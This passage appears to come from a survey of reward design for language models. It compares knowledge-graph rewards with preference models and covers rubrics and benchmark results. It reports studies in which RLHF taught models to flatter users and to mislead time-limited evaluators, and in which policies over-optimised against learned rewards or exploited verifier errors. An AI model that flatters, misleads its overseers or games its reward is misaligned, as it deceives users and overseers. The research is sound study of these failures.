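| Main cost | Human comparisons | Building the source and the verifier |
| Covers | Anything raters can judge | Claims the source covers |
| Auditing | Testing scores on known cases | Looking up the entry behind a verdict |
| Goes out of date when | Raters' beliefs or the policy's outputs change | Facts change |
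| Typical failure when optimised hard | Flattery, false confidence, padding | Very short answers, copied vocabulary, exploited verifier errors |

Raters can produce many preference pairs by ranking several answers at once. A contractor who ranked nine answers for Ouyang and colleagues, the most they showed at once, produced 36 pairs. But the preference model that Li, Chang and colleagues compared with PrefBERT was trained on about 80,000 pairs, and a specialist field needs raters who know the subject. Once trained, a preference model needs only one pass over each answer, whereas checking claims against documents can take dozens of searches. The preference model can therefore be cheaper to run even if it was more expensive to build. None of these studies gives a price per label, so it is hard to say when one approach becomes cheaper overall.

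Rewards drawn from a knowledge source are easier to audit than those from a preference model, at least when the verifier is a simple lookup. If a policy earns reward for recommending cisapride, anyone with access to the knowledge graph can find the triple responsible and remove it. A preference model has no such entry, so a developer has to infer the problem from test cases and collect new comparisons. This advantage shrinks when the verifier is a language model, because its verdicts can be as hard to explain as a preference model's scores.

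Whether the reward comes from a graph or a preference model, the policy needs further training after the reward is corrected. A preference model, unlike a graph, can also become outdated as the policy changes, because the policy may write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Malik and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found a similar effect when the reward model and policy were mismatched in other ways. Policies improved much less when the reward model had been built from a different starting model or had learned from different prompts, even if it scored well on the benchmark.

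### Raters who reward confidence and agreement

When raters can't easily tell whether an answer is true, they may reward how it sounds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct answer.

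Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made their models no better at the tasks but better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check the answers. The rate at which these evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

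Collecting new ratings may not solve the problem. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated flattering responses as higher in quality and trusted them more. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that reward models often favour polished falsehoods, and builds a formal model of hallucination on that assumption.

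Checking a claim about metoclopramide against a knowledge graph gives the same result whatever the user believes. A language-model verifier is less reliable because stock phrases can also cause it to misjudge answers.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a learned reward. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

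Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the KL coefficient). The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). So a policy that drifts about 2.7 times as far as the best distance loses everything it had gained. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = 4.5 and the gain is gone by d = 12.2.

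Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

Later studies tried to delay the peak or looked for it in other training methods. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models conservatively, for example by using the lowest score, and largely prevented the decline in a similar set-up. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles because all the models in one can share the same mistake. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

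There don't seem to be comparable curves for knowledge-based rewards. A source with accurate entries and a reliable verifier should allow more optimisation before factual accuracy falls, but someone would need to test this prediction by plotting expert grades against KL divergence.

### How well reward models detect false answers

*RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The factuality area has 475 prompts, and its false answers include both ordinary model mistakes and subtle errors that a model was prompted to make. Two language models judged each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if both agreed.

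The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Focus" tests whether a reward model prefers an answer that is on topic:

| Model | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
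| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |

The rows marked "judge" show language models that write out a rating or a choice, and the other rows show models that output a score directly. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

These scores may understate how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to a single false one. A model that ranks the correct answer above all three false answers 84.6% of the time ranks it above a single one between about 85% and 95% of the time, depending on how closely its mistakes are related. But the benchmark's false answers weren't written to get a high score from that particular reward model, whereas a policy is trained to produce answers that the model scores highly.

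Some of the labels are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious factuality items and judged about half to be mislabeled. Those mislabels are only about 2% of the factuality prompts, though the audit didn't check the rest. In another flagged item, about an early handheld computer, one answer had the wrong specifications and another had the wrong years, and strong models disagreed about which was better. A preference label has to pick one of them, while a verifier with a suitable source could mark both as contradicted.

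Long answers are harder for reward models to judge. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers that averaged about 3,000 tokens. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest overall score, 74.9%, but the lowest score of all the listed models, 57.3%, on answers based on retrieved documents. That task is the closest to checking against a source. Language models chose the preferred answers for it, so the low score shows disagreement with those models and not necessarily with people.

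Huang and colleagues also inserted single errors into otherwise good answers. For both kinds of reward model, accuracy depended on where the error was. Judges that wrote out a verdict were also sensitive to the length of the answer, but models that output a score directly were not.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and measured the resulting policies on nine tasks. When the reward model and policy were well matched, policies performed about equally well for benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the first version of RewardBench, higher scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Benchmark scores are better at predicting how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. Across 113 reward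 models, the correlation between the *RewardBench 2* score and performance at picking the best of 16 answers was 0.87.

### What a knowledge source cannot judge

Preference models are strongest in the safety and focus columns, where a source of facts gives little help. An answer can contain only supported claims and still be off topic, rude or too technical for a frightened patient. Accurate instructions for making a poison would get a perfect score for factual precision. A graph also can't settle whether a patient with mild symptoms should accept a drug's side effects, because that depends on what the patient values. On contested questions, a reward based on a graph that records only one position would penalise a fair account of the dispute.

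Fiction is another difficulty. One flagged item in *RewardBench 2* asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled as correct says that Venus is hot, and the audit counts this as a mislabel because the answer ignores the hypothetical. A verifier that treated the request as factual would make the same mistake and mark any good description as contradicted.

Knowledge-based rewards also contain human judgment, but it enters earlier, when people build or choose the knowledge source. The RLKGF reward uses no human ratings of answers, and the paper's title includes "Without Human Annotations". To build the MED-D dataset, however, Yan and colleagues filtered 14,277 medical records and chose 20 diseases that could be diagnosed without further tests. Medical experts helped to identify 351 symptoms and reviewed the standardised terms. The model can't get any reward for naming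 a disease outside the graph, however well it fits the patient. Similarly, when Stephen and Jha chose one textbook and 40 relation types, they decided which claims about neuroscience their model could be rewarded for.

These decisions are easier to inspect than thousands of separate ratings, but a mistake in one of them has a wider effect. A poorly chosen relation type affects every question that uses it, rather than the few pairs a careless rater would affect.

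### Direct comparisons

Yan and colleagues call RLKGF a viable alternative to RLHF, but they compared it with training on preferences from AI models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. Its lead over RLAIF therefore doesn't show how it would compare with training on doctors' preferences. Doctors might recognise patterns that are missing from the graph, or they might disagree with each other so often that the graph would do better.

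No published study seems to have compared a knowledge-based reward with a reward model learned from human-labelled preferences by training the same policy on the same task with each. The main papers on knowledge-based rewards don't report such a comparison, though one may exist under different terminology.

The closest experiments each lack one side of the comparison:

- Li, Chang and colleagues included a preference model, but their other rewards compared answers with a reference text instead of checking facts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 rated the preference model's results at 3.79 out of 5 and PrefBERT's at 3.74. Word overlap (ROUGE-L) reached only 2.62, below the untrained model's 3.21.
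- Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their binary check against documents with a language model that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. They also trained a DPO baseline on factual preferences, using only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10% so that it couldn't simply learn to prefer a certain length.

Even a "preference model" may rely little on human preferences. Malik and colleagues note that preference data can come from human rankings, language-model judgments or known correct answers.

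A fair test would give both approaches the same starting model, prompts and total budget, including the cost of building the graph. Independent experts would grade the answers without knowing which reward each model was trained with. Some questions would have to cover material outside the graph, where the preference model should have its clearest advantage.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, and it can combine factual checks with judgments about quality. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe their method as a middle ground between checking for a correct answer and ranking by preference. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. A judge (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether the policy's answer meets each one, and the reward is

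R = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights w_j are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that does the calculation correctly but recommends the full 780 fails on the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning about overcorrection. It still earns 2.7/5.3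 = 0.51, because a weighted sum lets correct working compensate for dangerous advice.

Gunjal and colleagues explain that pitfalls are worded positively, so that meeting them earns reward, but the pitfall in this example reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that applied the formula literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. Such errors could be one reason why removing all the pitfalls made no difference to their results (37.2% either way). Their own explanation is that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

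They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics written by doctors:

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9 |
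| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but 7.8 of those points come from showing the judge a reference answer. The paper says even the weakest rubric significantly surpassed the rating with a reference, although the difference is only 0.3 points. HealthBench also favours this method, because the test and the training reward both use rubrics. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, the relative improvement over plain ratings was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on the full HealthBench.

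The experiment suggests that much of the benefit of rubrics comes from giving the judge reliable information about the question. A knowledge graph could supply that information where no reference answer exists, and separate criteria could cover tone and clarity. The experiment doesn't show that rubrics beat RLHF, because none of its baselines was a reward model trained on preferences.

### Using both signals

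The simplest way to combine a factual reward with a preference model's score is to add them. For KLCF, Li and colleagues add 0.1 times the score of a small preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, to the factual reward. They include it to keep the writing readable, because they train directly from a base model and consider the usual KL penalty unsuitable for that.

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so a preference score can outweigh the factual reward even with a weight of 0.1. If a plain true answer has a factual reward of 1.0 and a fluent false one has 0.2, the false answer gets the higher total reward when its preference score is more than 8 points higher. The published formula doesn't rescale the preference score, so its influence depends on how widely the scores vary within a group. Passing the score through σ first would limit its contribution to 0.1.

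The preference score also didn't prevent the model from saying too little. According to the formula, the truthfulness-only run still included this score, yet the run nearly halved recall on LongWiki and had a win rate of only 15.3% on Factory, another test of long factual answers.

The training run that started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used a KL penalty in place of the preference score. The model's FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and its answers won 97.6% of comparisons with the original model's on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory. An instruction-trained model may therefore not need a preference score to stay readable. But all four benchmarks in the study test long factual answers, so they don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics, coding or ordinary conversation.

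Other mixed systems raise concerns about general ability. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, which trains for both accuracy and following instructions, its factual precision on biographies was 54.2, above the published 47.9. But its answers to general instructions beat those from a model with standard training in only 37.7% of comparisons, below the published 51.2%. The researchers had to use different reward models and a different judge, which may explain part of the gap.

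They also did a short run with the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The resulting model lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though a full run might turn out differently.

General training data may even be necessary for the factual gains. FactAlign, another method in the same study, had a published gain of 24.8 points in factual F1. It showed a loss when trained without its general-domain data, of 0.41 points in the original researchers' tests and 2.64 points in tests by Amatya and colleagues.

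A designer can also choose the reward by type of question instead of adding the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that uses verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture outperformed either signal alone. Separating the questions avoids trading accuracy against a pleasant style within a single score, but many medical questions need both accuracy and tact. For those, the preference score could rank only the answers that the verifier has not contradicted, so that style could never make up for a detected falsehood.
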